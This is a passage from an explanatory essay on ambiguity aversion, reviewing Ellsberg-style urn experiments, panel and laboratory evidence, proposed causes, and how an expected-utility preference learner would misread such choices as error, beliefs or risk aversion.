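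The chooser with the two urns, who allows the chance of red to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, would value a bet on red the same as a known 30% chance, and likewise a bet on black, so her two figures add up to only 60%. She is far more ambiguity-averse than the typical Dutch participant. By the median estimate, a participant values a bet on an event they think is 50% likely the same as a known chance of about 47%. That figure is below 37% in a quarter of the estimates and above 55% in another quarter, where the participant prefers the unknown odds. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found that their average was close to those in earlier studies of large samples, including one by Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016) that used urns.

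They then sorted the participants into four groups. About 30% were close to neutral, 27% were averse, 23% were seeking, and 20% answered so erratically that their attitude was hard to determine. The near-neutral participants had the most education and scored highest on a numeracy test, while the erratic ones were the oldest and scored lowest. Women made up 61% of the averse group. The revised study, *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025), renamed the first group from "near SEU", for subjective expected utility, to "near ambiguity neutral". The new name is more accurate because the questions compare unknown odds with known odds, and so do not test whether a person maximises expected utility when she knows all the odds.

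The attitudes also predicted how people invested their own money. Members of the averse group were 23 percentage points less likely than near-neutral people to own risky assets such as shares. The gap shrank to 8 points when the researchers controlled for wealth, education, numeracy, risk aversion and other characteristics.

### Unlikely gains, losses and familiar sources

Each of Ellsberg's two urns offers about a one-half chance of winning. When winning is less likely, many people prefer the unknown odds. In the Dutch data, the average matching probability was 35% for a rise of more than 10% in the index and 37% for a fall of more than 5%. These add up to 72%, but the average for a bet that won in either case was only 42%. People thus valued the two narrow bets highly relative to the broad one. Von Gaudecker and colleagues call this pattern *likelihood insensitivity*, because a person's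 willingness to bet changes less than her belief about how likely the event is.

Their estimates imply the following matching probabilities for a typical member of each group:

| Group | Share of sample | Event she thinks 25% likely | 50% likely | 75% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| Averse | 27% | 28% | 35% | 42% |
| Seeking | 23% | 46% | 55% | 64% |
| Erratic | 20% | 33% | 46% | 59% |

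Even the averse group slightly prefers unknown odds when an event is 25% likely, and the seeking group prefers known odds when an event is 75% likely. An experimenter would therefore find ambiguity aversion in every group by asking only about likely events, and ambiguity seeking in every group by asking only about unlikely ones.

Maxmin cannot produce this pattern, but α-maxmin can, because it gives some weight to the best case. The median estimates fit a person who considers a wide range of chances and puts 55% of the weight on the worst case and 45% on the best. For an event she thinks 25% likely, she considers any chance from 10% to 70%, so a bet with a prize of 100 is worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 70 = 37 to her. For an event she thinks 75% likely, the range runs from 30% to 90%, and the bet is worth 57. Her weights are the same for both bets, but the range lies mostly above her best guess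 for the unlikely event and mostly below it for the likely one. Under maxmin she would value the two bets at 10 and 30. The smooth model with a concave φ cannot produce the pattern either, because under it a bet is never worth more than its expected utility under the average prior.

Urn experiments had found the same reversal long before. Trautmann and van de Kuilen reviewed them in 2015 and found that people avoided unknown odds when gains were likely, but preferred them when gains were unlikely or when they stood to lose money. A later experiment by Kocher and colleagues also varied how likely the outcomes were and included losses. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, take its results to mean that people may be ambiguity averse only when gains are moderately to highly likely.

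Bodenberger and Thommes found a similar pattern when they made the odds vague by describing them in words. They gave 200 British participants tickets that could win 200 pence and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some participants were told the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and others as a phrase, such as "likely". Those given a phrase set lower prices when the chance was medium or high. The difference remained when the researchers compared only participants who took the phrase to mean the intended number, so misreading does not fully explain it.

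Ambiguity aversion also depends on the source of the uncertainty. In one round, the Dutch participants bet on how warm the coming winter would be. On average they were slightly less averse to these bets than to bets on the stock index, but their willingness to bet changed even less with their beliefs. Reviewers have studied home bias, the tendency of investors to hold shares from their own country, as possible evidence that people mind unknown odds less when the source is familiar. An observer who measures someone's attitude with an urn therefore cannot assume that it is the same for her investments.

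### Dividing money among three securities

A choice between two bets shows only which one a person prefers. Ahn and colleagues learned more from each choice by letting people decide how much ambiguity to bear. Their 154 subjects were students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. In each of 50 rounds, a subject divided a budget among three securities, whose prices changed from round to round, and a computer then picked one of the securities. The experimenters paid each subject for one round picked at random. She earned 50 cents for each token she held in the security the computer had picked in that round, and nothing for the rest.

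Subjects knew that the computer had a one-third chance of picking one particular security, but they did not know how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. A subject could avoid ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two securities with unknown odds, which gave her a one-third chance of one known amount and a two-thirds chance of another.

Ellsberg's pattern can appear in this setting over two rounds. Suppose the security with known odds has the middle price in both rounds, while the other two swap the lowest and highest prices. If a subject buys more of the known-odds security than of either other security in both rounds, she buys less of a cheaper security each time. As with the three-colour urn, no single prior fits both choices, because each unknown-odds security would need a chance of paying below one third, but their chances must add up to two thirds.

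Ahn and colleagues measured how often subjects held similar amounts of two securities, after excluding choices with similar amounts of all three or almost none of one. In 32.4% of the remaining choices, subjects split their holdings of the two unknown-odds securities about evenly, with each making up 45% to 55% of the pair. They did so in 26.4% and 28.2% of choices for the two pairs that combined a known-odds and an unknown-odds security. Risk aversion leads people to balance all three pairs, so the difference of four to six percentage points suggests ambiguity aversion.

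Some subjects repeatedly held equal amounts of the two unknown-odds securities, which fits the kinked form of ambiguity aversion but not the smooth one. But some also held equal amounts of a known-odds and an unknown-odds security, which neither form predicts. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to *pessimism*, a tendency to give the worst outcome more weight than its probability, even when the odds are known. They classified 24.7% of subjects as pessimistic or optimistic, about twice as many as they classified as ambiguity averse or ambiguity seeking.

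### How consistent are the choices?

Ahn and colleagues had to assume a particular shape for the utility function. If that shape is wrong, they may have attributed the resulting error to subjects' attitudes toward ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues analysed the same 7,700 choices without that assumption. They measured how closely each subject's choices fit a given theory, allowing any utility function that increases with money.

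Dembo and colleagues measure consistency with a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a subject has 100 to spend on two securities. In the first round, one token of X costs 1 and one token of Y costs 2, and she buys 20 X and 40 Y. In the second round the prices swap, and she buys 40 X and 20 Y. In each round, the combination she bought in the other round would have cost only 80. She chose each combination over the other when the other was cheaper, so no stable ranking explains both choices. The contradiction disappears if her budget in each round is treated as 80, because neither choice then shows that she strictly preferred what she bought. Her score is therefore 0.8, which Dembo and colleagues would describe as wasting up to 20% of her money.

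They calculated this score for four standards, each stricter than the one before:

- *Any stable ranking*: the subject ranks all combinations consistently and prefers more money to less.
- *Several priors*: she also treats the two unknown-odds securities alike, and never picks a combination that is clearly worse given the odds she knows. The kinked and smooth ambiguity models both meet this standard.
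- *Single prior*: she treats all three securities alike, as if each had a chance of one third. She may still be pessimistic.
- *Expected utility*: she maximises average utility, with a chance of one third for each security.

They also tested the kinked ambiguity model. It values a combination as follows:

value = 1/3 × U(known-odds payoff) + 2/3 × [α × U(lower unknown-odds payoff) + (1 − α) × U(higher unknown-odds payoff)]

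At α = 1/2 the kinked model is the same as expected utility, and a higher α means more ambiguity aversion, so the model never scores below expected utility. It also never scores above the several-priors standard, but it can score above or below the single-prior standard. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model, because its predictions depend on the utility function, φ and the weights on the priors, none of which they could observe. The smooth model's score cannot exceed the several-priors score either.

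No subject obeyed expected utility perfectly, and only 20 of the 154 had a perfectly stable ranking of any kind. The shares of subjects above three levels of the score were:

| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Single prior | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Kinked ambiguity model | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Single prior or kinked model, whichever fits the person better | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
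| Several priors | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

The kinked model fitted better for 42.9% of subjects, the single-prior standard fitted better for 44.8%, and the two tied for the rest. The 42.9% is not the share of people who are averse to ambiguity, because the kinked model also allows a preference for unknown odds and the count treats small and large advantages alike. For just over half of the subjects, the better of the two models reduced the apparent waste by more than 2.5% of the budget compared with expected utility.

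Some subjects followed clear rules. One spent the same amount on each security, as a person with logarithmic utility would if the chances were equal, and scored 0.99 under expected utility. Another almost always bought nearly equal amounts of the two unknown-odds securities but a different amount of the third, and scored only 0.66 under expected utility, 0.85 under the kinked model and 0.93 under several priors. A learner that assumed expected utility would treat much of this behaviour as error, although it follows a simple rule.

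Such strong aversion was rare. The best-fitting α was slightly above one half for the typical subject and below 0.65 for nearly everyone. At α = 0.55, a person holds equal amounts of the two unknown-odds securities only when the more expensive one costs at most 1.22 times as much as the other. If the chooser with the two urns took part and applied her range of 0.3 to 0.7 to how the two securities divide their two thirds, her α would be 0.7, and she would hold equal amounts until one cost 2.33 times as much as the other. The median Dutch participant's answers imply an α of about 0.53, so the typical aversion is mild under two very different methods. However, when several values fitted equally well, Dembo and colleagues chose the one closest to one half, so their estimates may be biased towards neutrality.

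### Why unknown odds leave more room for other theories

Dembo and colleagues compared these results with an experiment in which 168 other subjects faced the same task but knew that each security had a one-third chance of paying out. Scores for expected utility were statistically indistinguishable in the two experiments, as were scores for a stable ranking, so unknown odds did not detectably make people less consistent or move them further from expected utility.

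Other theories could explain a larger share of the departure from expected utility when the odds were unknown. With known odds, most of the departure consisted of contradictions and clearly inferior choices, which the main rival theories cannot explain either. The part that those theories could explain was only about a fifth as large. With unknown odds, the two parts were similar in size, and the part that a theory with several priors could explain was larger for 80 of the 154 subjects.

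A subject may treat two of three securities alike but the third differently. If she knows that all three are equally likely to pay, the difference is a mistake. If she does not know the odds for the two she treats alike, she may be avoiding ambiguity, and a theory with several priors can explain her choices. Two groups can therefore be equally far from expected utility, even though attitudes to ambiguity account for more of one group's departure.

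Some of this extra room comes from the several-priors standard itself, which allows more choices than the single-prior standard because it requires people to treat only two securities alike. To account for this, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random but had the same single-prior scores as the real ones. Allowing several priors raised the real subjects' scores by more, so their departures from the single-prior standard were not just random error. The check would have been stronger if they had also applied the several-priors standard to the subjects who knew the odds. People who know the odds still make patterned mistakes, and any improvement in their scores would show how much room the standard creates when there is no ambiguity.

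### Does the same person stay averse?

Within one session, the differences between people are reliable. Dembo and colleagues repeatedly drew half of each subject's 50 choices and checked whether the part that several priors could explain stayed larger, or stayed smaller, than the part they could not. The result was statistically clear for 140 of the 154 subjects. But each subject made all their choices in one sitting, so the test cannot show how anyone would choose a month later.

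Von Gaudecker and colleagues estimated each person's aversion separately in each round of the Dutch panel, which covers two and a half years. The estimates from the first three rounds correlated only about 0.25 with those from the last three. Studies that measure risk aversion twice find correlations between 0.13 and 0.48. A low correlation could mean that attitudes change, or that a single round measures them badly. Careless answers were common, with 55% of participants in an average round valuing at least one bet more highly than another that won in all the same cases and more.

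To separate change from error, the researchers used several early measurements of each person. If errors in different rounds are unrelated, two early measurements vary together only because both reflect the person's real attitude at the time. If that attitude lasts, an early and a late measurement should vary together just as much, so the ratio of the early-late covariance to the early-early covariance should be 1. The ratio would be lower if people's attitudes had shifted relative to one another in the meantime. The estimate was 0.95, or 0.98 after controls for characteristics such as age and education, and neither figure differed significantly from 1.

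This is good evidence that the ranking of people from least to most averse lasts for years, but weaker evidence that the ranking reflects a lasting preference. The correction removes only errors that vary from round to round, so a person who misunderstands the questions in the same way every time would still appear to have a stable attitude.

A stable attitude can still be hard to measure. With a correlation of 0.25, only about a quarter of the variation between people in a single round reflects lasting differences, and the rest is error. Averaging six rounds would raise that share to about two thirds, and averaging twelve would raise it to 80%. An observer of one short session can therefore learn much more about a population than about any one person in it.

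Average aversion fell slightly between the first round and the last, but was temporarily higher in May 2020, soon after the pandemic had shaken the stock market. People who were more averse to bets on the stock index were also more averse to bets on winter temperatures. After the correction for error, aversion carried over almost completely from one source to the other, while likelihood insensitivity carried over only in part, with a coefficient of about 0.6. This fits the view that people dislike ambiguity similarly in both subjects but find one more ambiguous than the other.

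There is less evidence on whether people's choices about urns are equally stable. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, August 2026) contains 4,486 decisions that could help answer the question. Participants stated how much they would stake to bet on different urns. They knew the exact contents of some urns, and neither the number of balls nor the colours in others. Several urns had the partly known contents of Ellsberg's examples. The release does not estimate how stable the participants' attitudes were.

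Most of the 203 laboratory participants came only once, and 14 came twice. The online study is more useful for judging stability, because 30 of its 43 participants came at least twice and 15 came four times. However, the stakes are an inexact measure of what the bets were worth to people. Participants who staked more were more likely to play, but those who played paid their own stake, which gave them a reason to offer less. If a participant learned over several sessions how little she needed to offer, her stakes would fall even if her attitude to ambiguity stayed the same. The gap between her stakes on known and unknown urns in the same session is a better measure of that attitude, as long as she understates both by a similar amount.

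## What makes people avoid unknown odds?

Even a lasting aversion to unknown odds can rest on a mistake. People may get the arithmetic wrong or wrongly suspect a trick, and a preference learner might do better to correct for such mistakes than to treat them as tastes and apply them to new decisions. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, makes the same distinction for policy-makers, who he thinks should take account of people's preferences but not their mistakes.

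### Trouble with two-stage lotteries

A bet on an unknown urn has two stages. First something determines the urn's contents, and then someone draws a ball. In a *compound lottery*, the odds are known at both stages, as when a fair coin decides whether an urn of 100 balls contains 30 or 70 red ones. To *reduce* this lottery is to combine the two stages and find that the chance of red is one half. People who can't do this may avoid the coin-toss urn, and perhaps they avoid the unknown urn for the same reason.

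Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns of ten balls each. Subjects picked their own winning colour, which left little room to rig an urn against them, and named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer then made a random offer for each bet. Subjects sold the bet for the offered amount if it was above their price and played the bet otherwise, so they had good reason to state their true value. In the main experiment, 104 people could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in a second experiment, 38 people could win 20.

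| What subjects knew about the urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 5 red and 5 black balls | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| Nothing about the proportions | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| A random ticket sets the number of red balls, from 0 to 10 | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| A random ticket makes all the balls red or all black | 0.95 | 7.74 |

Anyone who reduces the two ticket lotteries to their overall odds will price them like the known urn. Only 23 of the 142 subjects priced all three alike, and 22 of those put the same price on the unknown urn. Of the other 119, 113 priced the known and unknown urns differently. These results fit poorly with maxmin and with the smooth model as originally interpreted, because both describe a person who handles known odds correctly and still dislikes the unknown urn, and Halevy found only one such subject.

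Careless pricing can inflate both this association and the count of non-neutral subjects. The two comparisons use the same price for the known urn, so one error in that price makes a subject look non-neutral toward ambiguity and also confused by compound lotteries. Seventeen subjects priced every urn at exactly half the prize. They may have calculated that value, or they may just like round numbers. The association remained when Halevy excluded them.

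Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a much weaker link between ambiguity aversion and failing to reduce compound lotteries. They offered 115 students in France bets worth €50 on urns of two balls. Four of the 17 students who reduced every compound lottery were still averse to ambiguity, and 17 of the 30 who were neutral to ambiguity failed to reduce. Four students are too few to prove much, but all four were advanced engineering students from an elite school, who should have found the arithmetic easiest. Engineers were also less likely than other students to be neutral to ambiguity (20% against 37.5%), and no more likely to reduce compound lotteries.

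A correlation doesn't show which attitude causes the other, so Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, changed one of them by teaching a randomly chosen group to reduce compound lotteries, using a booklet of worked examples, a calculator and practice questions. The control group studied three rules of Dutch grammar instead. Both groups then gave matching probabilities for an event and its opposite, as in the Dutch panel. The events involved compound lotteries, envelopes of coloured stones in unknown proportions, and the share prices of companies listed in Hong Kong.

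If people see unknown odds as a compound lottery, and dislike compound lotteries even when they understand them, the lesson should change neither aversion. If they dislike unknown odds and compound lotteries because they cannot reduce either to a single probability, the lesson should weaken both aversions. Wu and colleagues also considered the reverse possibility, that people dislike ambiguity for its own sake and a compound lottery looks ambiguous to anyone who cannot work out its odds. In that case, the lesson should remove only the aversion to compound lotteries.

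The results fit this last account. In the control group, aversion to compound lotteries and aversion to the envelopes with unknown contents correlated at 0.64 or 0.71, depending on the type of lottery. That is about as high as the correlation between two measurements of the same attitude. In the taught group, aversion to compound lotteries almost vanished, aversion to ambiguity stayed about the same, and the two were no longer significantly correlated. The findings in *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) fit this account too. Most of its subjects, who included policy-makers as well as students, correctly combined known odds into a single probability when the arithmetic was simple enough.

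Poor arithmetic therefore cannot be the main cause, though it may matter for some people. In a teaching experiment that Halevy reported in 2012, only 20% to 30% of subjects remained non-neutral toward ambiguity after learning to reduce compound lotteries, according to Abdellaoui and colleagues. Learning to combine a coin toss with a draw also doesn't tell someone what weights to put on the possible contents of an unknown urn.

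### Fear of someone who knows more

In most versions of Ellsberg's experiment, somebody knows what is in the unknown urn, usually the person offering the bet. People have good reason to be wary of such offers. A used car that the seller is eager to sell, for example, is often a bad car. An expected-utility maximiser would be wary too, so if subjects see the experimenter as a better-informed opponent, avoiding the unknown urn need not mean they dislike ambiguity.

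Letting subjects choose the winning colour deals with rigging, but the experimenter still knows more than they do. Chen removed this advantage by having the other participants create the uncertainty. In the unpaid version, 418 people in 16 sessions in Zurich each sent one of two symbols to everyone else. They could bet on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others had sent, and stated how much they valued each bet. The bets on symbols were more popular in 14 of the 16 sessions.

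In the paid version, each person's urn held one ball for every other participant, marked with the symbol that participant had sent. A winning bet paid €4. In the session that Chen describes in detail, 63% of 30 people bet on the urn and the rest bet on the coin. He concludes that very few people, if any, are averse to ambiguity to an economically meaningful extent.

That conclusion goes too far. The 63% is weak evidence by itself. Two of the four available bets were on the urn, so random choices would favour the urn at least that strongly about one time in ten. The unpaid sessions show a more consistent pattern, but their design gave subjects a new reason to bet on a symbol when it removed the information gap. Subjects could guess what others would send, and they tended to bet on the symbol they had sent themselves. Suppose someone thinks that between 52% and 80% of the others share her taste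 for one symbol. With a prize of 100, a maxmin chooser values a bet on that symbol at 52 and a bet on the coin at 50, so she bets on the symbol, however much she dislikes ambiguity. She would value a bet on the other symbol at only 20, and the two symbol values together would reveal her aversion. Chen concedes that better odds may have outweighed a small aversion, but this example shows that they can also outweigh a large one.

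Other attempts to remove the opponent have had mixed results. Oechssler and Roomets (2015) filled their urn by dropping balls through a board of nails, which volunteers had hammered in without knowing what it was for. Most subjects were still averse, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that the instructions described the aim as making the contents unpredictable, which may have put them off. But Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) found no aversion when fellow subjects filled the urn. In Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiment, a participant drew the two balls from a covered bag in front of everyone. The experimenter could not see the balls either, although the researchers knew what the bag held. Still, 85 of the 115 subjects valued the known and unknown urns differently. The Dutch participants were also averse to bets on the stock market six months ahead, which no experimenter could foresee.

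In some experiments, people probably avoid unknown odds partly because an opponent knows more than they do, and who fills the urn affects their choices. But people also avoid unknown odds when no one else knows them either.

### A habit carried into the laboratory

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, attribute the avoidance of unknown odds to habit. People often deal with sellers, rivals and bookmakers who can influence the odds or know them better, so they get used to avoiding bets whose odds they cannot check. In the laboratory, they apply this habit to an urn that nobody is manipulating. On this view, a subject may avoid the urn without believing that the experimenter is against her.

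Someone with this habit can make the same choices as a maxmin chooser. The chooser with the two urns behaves as if an opponent heard her bet and then set the chance of red at 0.3 or 0.7, whichever was worse for her. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that ambiguity-averse preferences in general can be read in a similar way. Choices between urns therefore cannot show whether a person has a taste for known odds or is responding to an opponent who doesn't exist.

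People may have other habits of this kind. Halevy and Feltkamp suggested in 2005 that people are used to facing the same source of uncertainty repeatedly. Suppose the unknown urn is equally likely to have a 0.3 or a 0.7 chance of red, and a person must bet on red in two draws with replacement. Her chances of losing both bets and of winning both are each 29%, against 25% with the known urn. The average is the same but the spread is wider, so a risk-averse person should prefer the known urn. This reason doesn't apply to a single draw, but she may still prefer the known urn out of habit.

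To test whether people avoid unknown odds out of sensible fear or habit, an experiment can offer a bet in which the unknown urn cannot have worse odds than the known one. In an experiment that Jabarian (2022) ran with Lazarus, people chose an urn and won if two balls drawn from it with replacement had the same colour. The chance of a match is one half for the known urn. If the unknown urn has a 0.3 chance of red, the chance of a match is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The lowest possible chance is one half, when the colours are evenly split, so even a hostile experimenter could not make the unknown urn the worse bet. Yet 55% of subjects bet on the known urn.

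Yang and Yao (2017) similarly reversed the bundling argument. They paid one prize if the first ball was white and another if the second was red, so that an uneven urn gave a narrower spread of winnings than the known one. A risk-averse person should then prefer the unknown urn, whatever she thinks about ambiguity. Depending on the treatment, 27% to 52% of subjects made choices that neither expected utility nor the usual ambiguity models allow.

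Both results fit the habit explanation, as long as the mere sight of unknown contents is enough to trigger the habit. They fit less well with a more refined version, in which clever subjects recognise when the habit does not apply. Al-Najjar and Weinstein read Halevy's data this way, but the French engineers were less often neutral to ambiguity than other students. The habit explanation is also hard to refute, because a habit can persist in almost any experiment that removes its original purpose. If the explanation is right, a learner should not correct for the habit everywhere, because the same caution that costs a person money at an urn protects her from a dishonest car dealer.

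### Feeling ignorant by comparison

Heath and Tversky (1991) let people bet either on events they had made predictions about or on a chance device with the same odds. People tended to prefer betting on the events when they felt knowledgeable about the subject, so feeling competent can apparently make up for not knowing the odds. Fox and Tversky (1995) proposed that people mind unknown odds mainly when they are reminded how little they know, for example by a clearer bet or a better-informed person. In their experiments, people who could compare an urn with known odds to one with unknown odds valued the known one more highly, but the gap was not significant among people who did not compare them.

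Halevy suggests instead that people may have only a vague idea of what any single urn is worth to them, and can rank urns only by comparing one with another. The absence of a gap would then reflect arbitrary prices rather than neutrality. The two explanations have opposite consequences for a learner, because the comparison creates an aversion if Fox and Tversky are right but reveals an existing one if Halevy is.

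Chow and Sarin (2002) separated odds that only the subject did not know from odds that nobody could know. People valued bets with unknowable odds less than bets with known odds, but more than bets whose odds only they did not know. Another person's knowledge therefore made a bet less attractive, as Fox and Tversky would expect. But people still preferred known odds when nobody had that knowledge, so comparison with a better-informed person cannot fully explain the preference. The bets with unknowable odds used an urn whose contents were chosen by a random draw, so difficulty with two-stage lotteries may explain part of the remaining preference.

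### Ellsberg choices that the ambiguity models forbid

All of these explanations compete with the idea that people simply have the preferences in the maxmin or smooth model. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, tested that idea directly. Their known urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and their unknown urn held 100 green and yellow balls. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow to win $10. They would first see two draws from the unknown urn, with replacement, and had to say in advance what they would bet on after each of the four possible results. Ellsberg had imagined a similar case, in which people first draw a small sample, but this experiment used real money and required a complete plan.

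Thirteen of the 27 subjects chose what looks like the obvious plan: green after two greens, yellow after two yellows, and white after one of each. It is never the best plan. Compare it with one that differs only after a mixed result, when it follows the colour of the first ball:

1. Green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely, whatever the urn holds.
2. Suppose 30 of the 100 balls are green. A bet on green then wins 30% of the time and a bet on yellow 70%, so following the first ball wins half the time on average.
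3. The same is true of any other composition, since the two chances always add up to 1. A bet on white wins only 49% of the time.

The order of the draws acts as a fair coin and removes the ambiguity. Under maxmin, the smooth model and most related models, a person never chooses an option that does worse than another in every state. Yet 18 of the 27 subjects (67%) chose such a plan, and 17 of them bet on white after both mixed results. Afterwards, 15 of the 17 said they would also have bet on white without the sample. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that both choices have the same motive, and that it cannot be ambiguity aversion as the models define it.

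With 27 subjects the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 83%, which is still far from zero. A bigger concern is that the mistake was small. Betting on white after mixed results lowers the overall chance of winning by at most half a percentage point, or five cents on a $10 prize, so subjects had little reason to look for the better plan. They may also have answered each of the four questions separately. After one green and one yellow ball, a maxmin chooser who ignores the other three questions would value either colour below 49 and bet on white. The models may describe single choices well and fail only when people could combine several choices into a hedge. Neither explanation applies to Jabarian's subjects, who made one choice and could have given up a good deal more than half a percentage point.

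### Do people change their minds when they hear the argument?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein adopt a test of rationality that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed. Under this test, a choice is rational for a person if she does not regret it after someone explains the decision to her without giving her new facts. Many people, for example, judge a detailed event more likely than a broader one that includes it, and are embarrassed when they see why that is impossible. If Ellsberg choices are the same kind of mistake, people should stop making them once the decision is explained.

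In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments against the choice they had made, whether or not it followed the sure-thing principle, and let them choose again. Most of those who had broken the principle broke it again. Chen reports that in Ellsberg's problem, 80% of subjects were still averse to ambiguity after reading the arguments. However, the sample was small and the bets were imaginary.

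*Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* describes a larger test with real incentives. The 147 subjects faced choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, in which all the odds are known. Two lotteries share a chance of the same prize, and many people switch from one lottery to the other when that shared prize changes. Switching violates the sure-thing principle. Subjects read an argument for the opposite choices and then chose again, and the violations persisted. The result supports Slovic and Tversky on the axiom but is only indirect evidence about unknown odds.

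People might also keep their answers out of stubbornness, or because the argument they were given was poor. Wu and colleagues' experiment makes stubbornness less likely. Their lesson was not an argument against ambiguity aversion, but subjects were willing to act on it. They changed how they dealt with compound lotteries, where the odds were known, and still avoided unknown odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would reply that people cannot be said to endorse the preference until they have seen where it leads when they make decisions in sequence, for example, to letting sunk costs influence their choices.

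These experiments don't rule out a taste for known odds or a deeply rooted habit, and either could explain why a person keeps her choice after hearing the case against it. A learner may do better to consider the kind of choice than its cause. Someone who prefers the known urn in Ellsberg's original bets gives up nothing she can be sure of, and the evidence favours treating the preference as her own. The case for correcting her choice is much stronger in Jabarian's bet, where preferring the known urn means accepting a chance of winning that is never better and usually worse.

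## What does an expected-utility learner conclude from these choices, and how wrong is it?

An expected-utility learner assumes that people maximise expected utility, perhaps with random error, so it has no parameter for a preference for known odds. When a person has that preference, the learner can only fit her choices by adjusting its estimates of her errors, beliefs and utility for money. Which of these estimates the preference distorts depends on what the analyst fixed in advance and which choices were recorded.

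Robotics researchers have raised this problem. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) calls expected utility a significant restriction, because human experts are likely to be averse to ambiguity as well as risk, especially in dangerous tasks such as driving. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that a robot relying on expected utility could make biased assumptions about people. The chooser with the two urns shows how large the mistakes can be. Her utility is linear in money, and she values a known even chance of winning 100 at 50 but a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at 30.

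### Mistaking the preference for random error

In the three-colour urn, the usual choices are "red" and "black or yellow", and under the logit rule their probabilities add up to 1. Let the prize have a utility of 1, let *p* be the learner's estimate of the person's chance of black, and let x = β(1/3 − *p*). The probability of "red" is then σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so the probability of making both usual choices is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)). This product is at most 1/4, which it reaches only when x = 0. That requires either *p* = 1/3, so that the person is indifferent, or β = 0, so that she chooses at random. In both cases, the learner treats each choice as having a 50% chance, even though the person chose deliberately.

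More data of the same kind does not help. Suppose she faces each choice ten times, and takes "red" nine times and "black or yellow" nine times. The best fit is still x = 0, which gives this sequence of choices a probability of about one in a million. A model in which she makes each of the usual choices 90% of the time would make the sequence about 1,600 times more probable. The fitting procedure still returns an estimate, so an analyst who never compares the expected-utility model with another may not realise that anything is wrong.

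The error can also spread to choices with known odds, because analysts often fit a single β to everything a person does. Suppose the chooser with the two urns picks between a sure 40 and a bet that pays 100, forty times in all:

| Bet offered against a sure 40 | Times offered | Times she takes the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Known even chance | 20 | 18 |
| Red from the unknown urn | 10 | 1 |
| Black from the unknown urn | 10 | 1 |

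She follows her own values in 36 of the 40 choices. Yet no expected-utility model with a logit rule fits the table better than random choice, whatever probability of red and utility for 40 the learner tries. Under expected utility, a bet on red and a bet on black are together worth as much as two bets with a known even chance, so her refusals of the unknown bets exactly cancel her acceptances of the known one. The learner therefore finds no evidence that she prefers any of these options to any other, even though her preferences are strong.

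### Mistaking the preference for a belief

An analyst may know that the person's utility is linear and use the learner to infer her beliefs. If the learner sees only bets on red, which she values at 30, it infers that she thinks the chance of red is 0.3 and the chance of black is 0.7. It would then pay up to 70 on her behalf for a bet on black, which she values at only 30. If it sees only bets on black, it infers that she thinks the chance of black is 0.3 and the chance of red is 0.7. If it sees both, no single belief fits, and the closest compromise is a chance of 0.5 for each color, which makes each bet worth 50.

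The mistake matters beyond her own purchases if the learner also uses her choices as evidence about the world. When an expert refuses to bet that a new drug will work, the learner lowers its estimate of the drug's chances, even though she might have refused just as firmly to bet that the drug will fail.

The Dutch panel shows how large the error is for real events. On average, participants valued a bet that the stock index would rise by more than 10% like a known 35% chance. A learner that saw only this bet would expect them to value the opposite bet like a 65% chance, but they valued it like a 51% chance. For a bet on a fall of more than 5%, the learner would expect 63% for the opposite bet, while the participants' average was 55%.

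### Mistaking the preference for risk aversion

The analyst may instead fix the belief. Nothing distinguishes red from black in the unknown urn, so a chance of 0.5 for each seems a natural assumption. The learner then has to explain her low prices through her utility for money. A common choice is the power function U(x) = x^(1 − r), in which r is zero for someone who is neutral to risk and higher for someone more averse to it. The learner looks for the r that makes a bet on red as good as a sure 30:

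1. The two are equally good if 0.5 × 100^(1 − r) = 30^(1 − r).
2. Dividing both sides by 100^(1 − r) gives 0.5 = 0.3^(1 − r).
3. Taking logarithms gives 1 − r = ln(0.5) / ln(0.3) ≈ 0.58, so r ≈ 0.42.

This fits her prices for red and black perfectly, so those data give the analyst no sign of trouble. The error appears when the learner values other bets:

| Bet | What it is worth to her | What the learner thinks it is worth to her |
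|---|---|---|
| Known 10% chance of 100 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Known 50% chance of 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Known 90% chance of 100 | 90 | 83 |
| Unknown urn, 100 on red and 40 on black | 58 | 67 |

An AI using these estimates would turn down a known even chance of 100 for a sure 35. It would also overinsure her, paying up to 70 for full cover worth 50 to her if she owned 100 and had a known even chance of losing it all. The last row shows that the learner can also take too much risk, because it uses equal chances for every bet, whereas she gives red a chance of only 0.3 when red is the better result.

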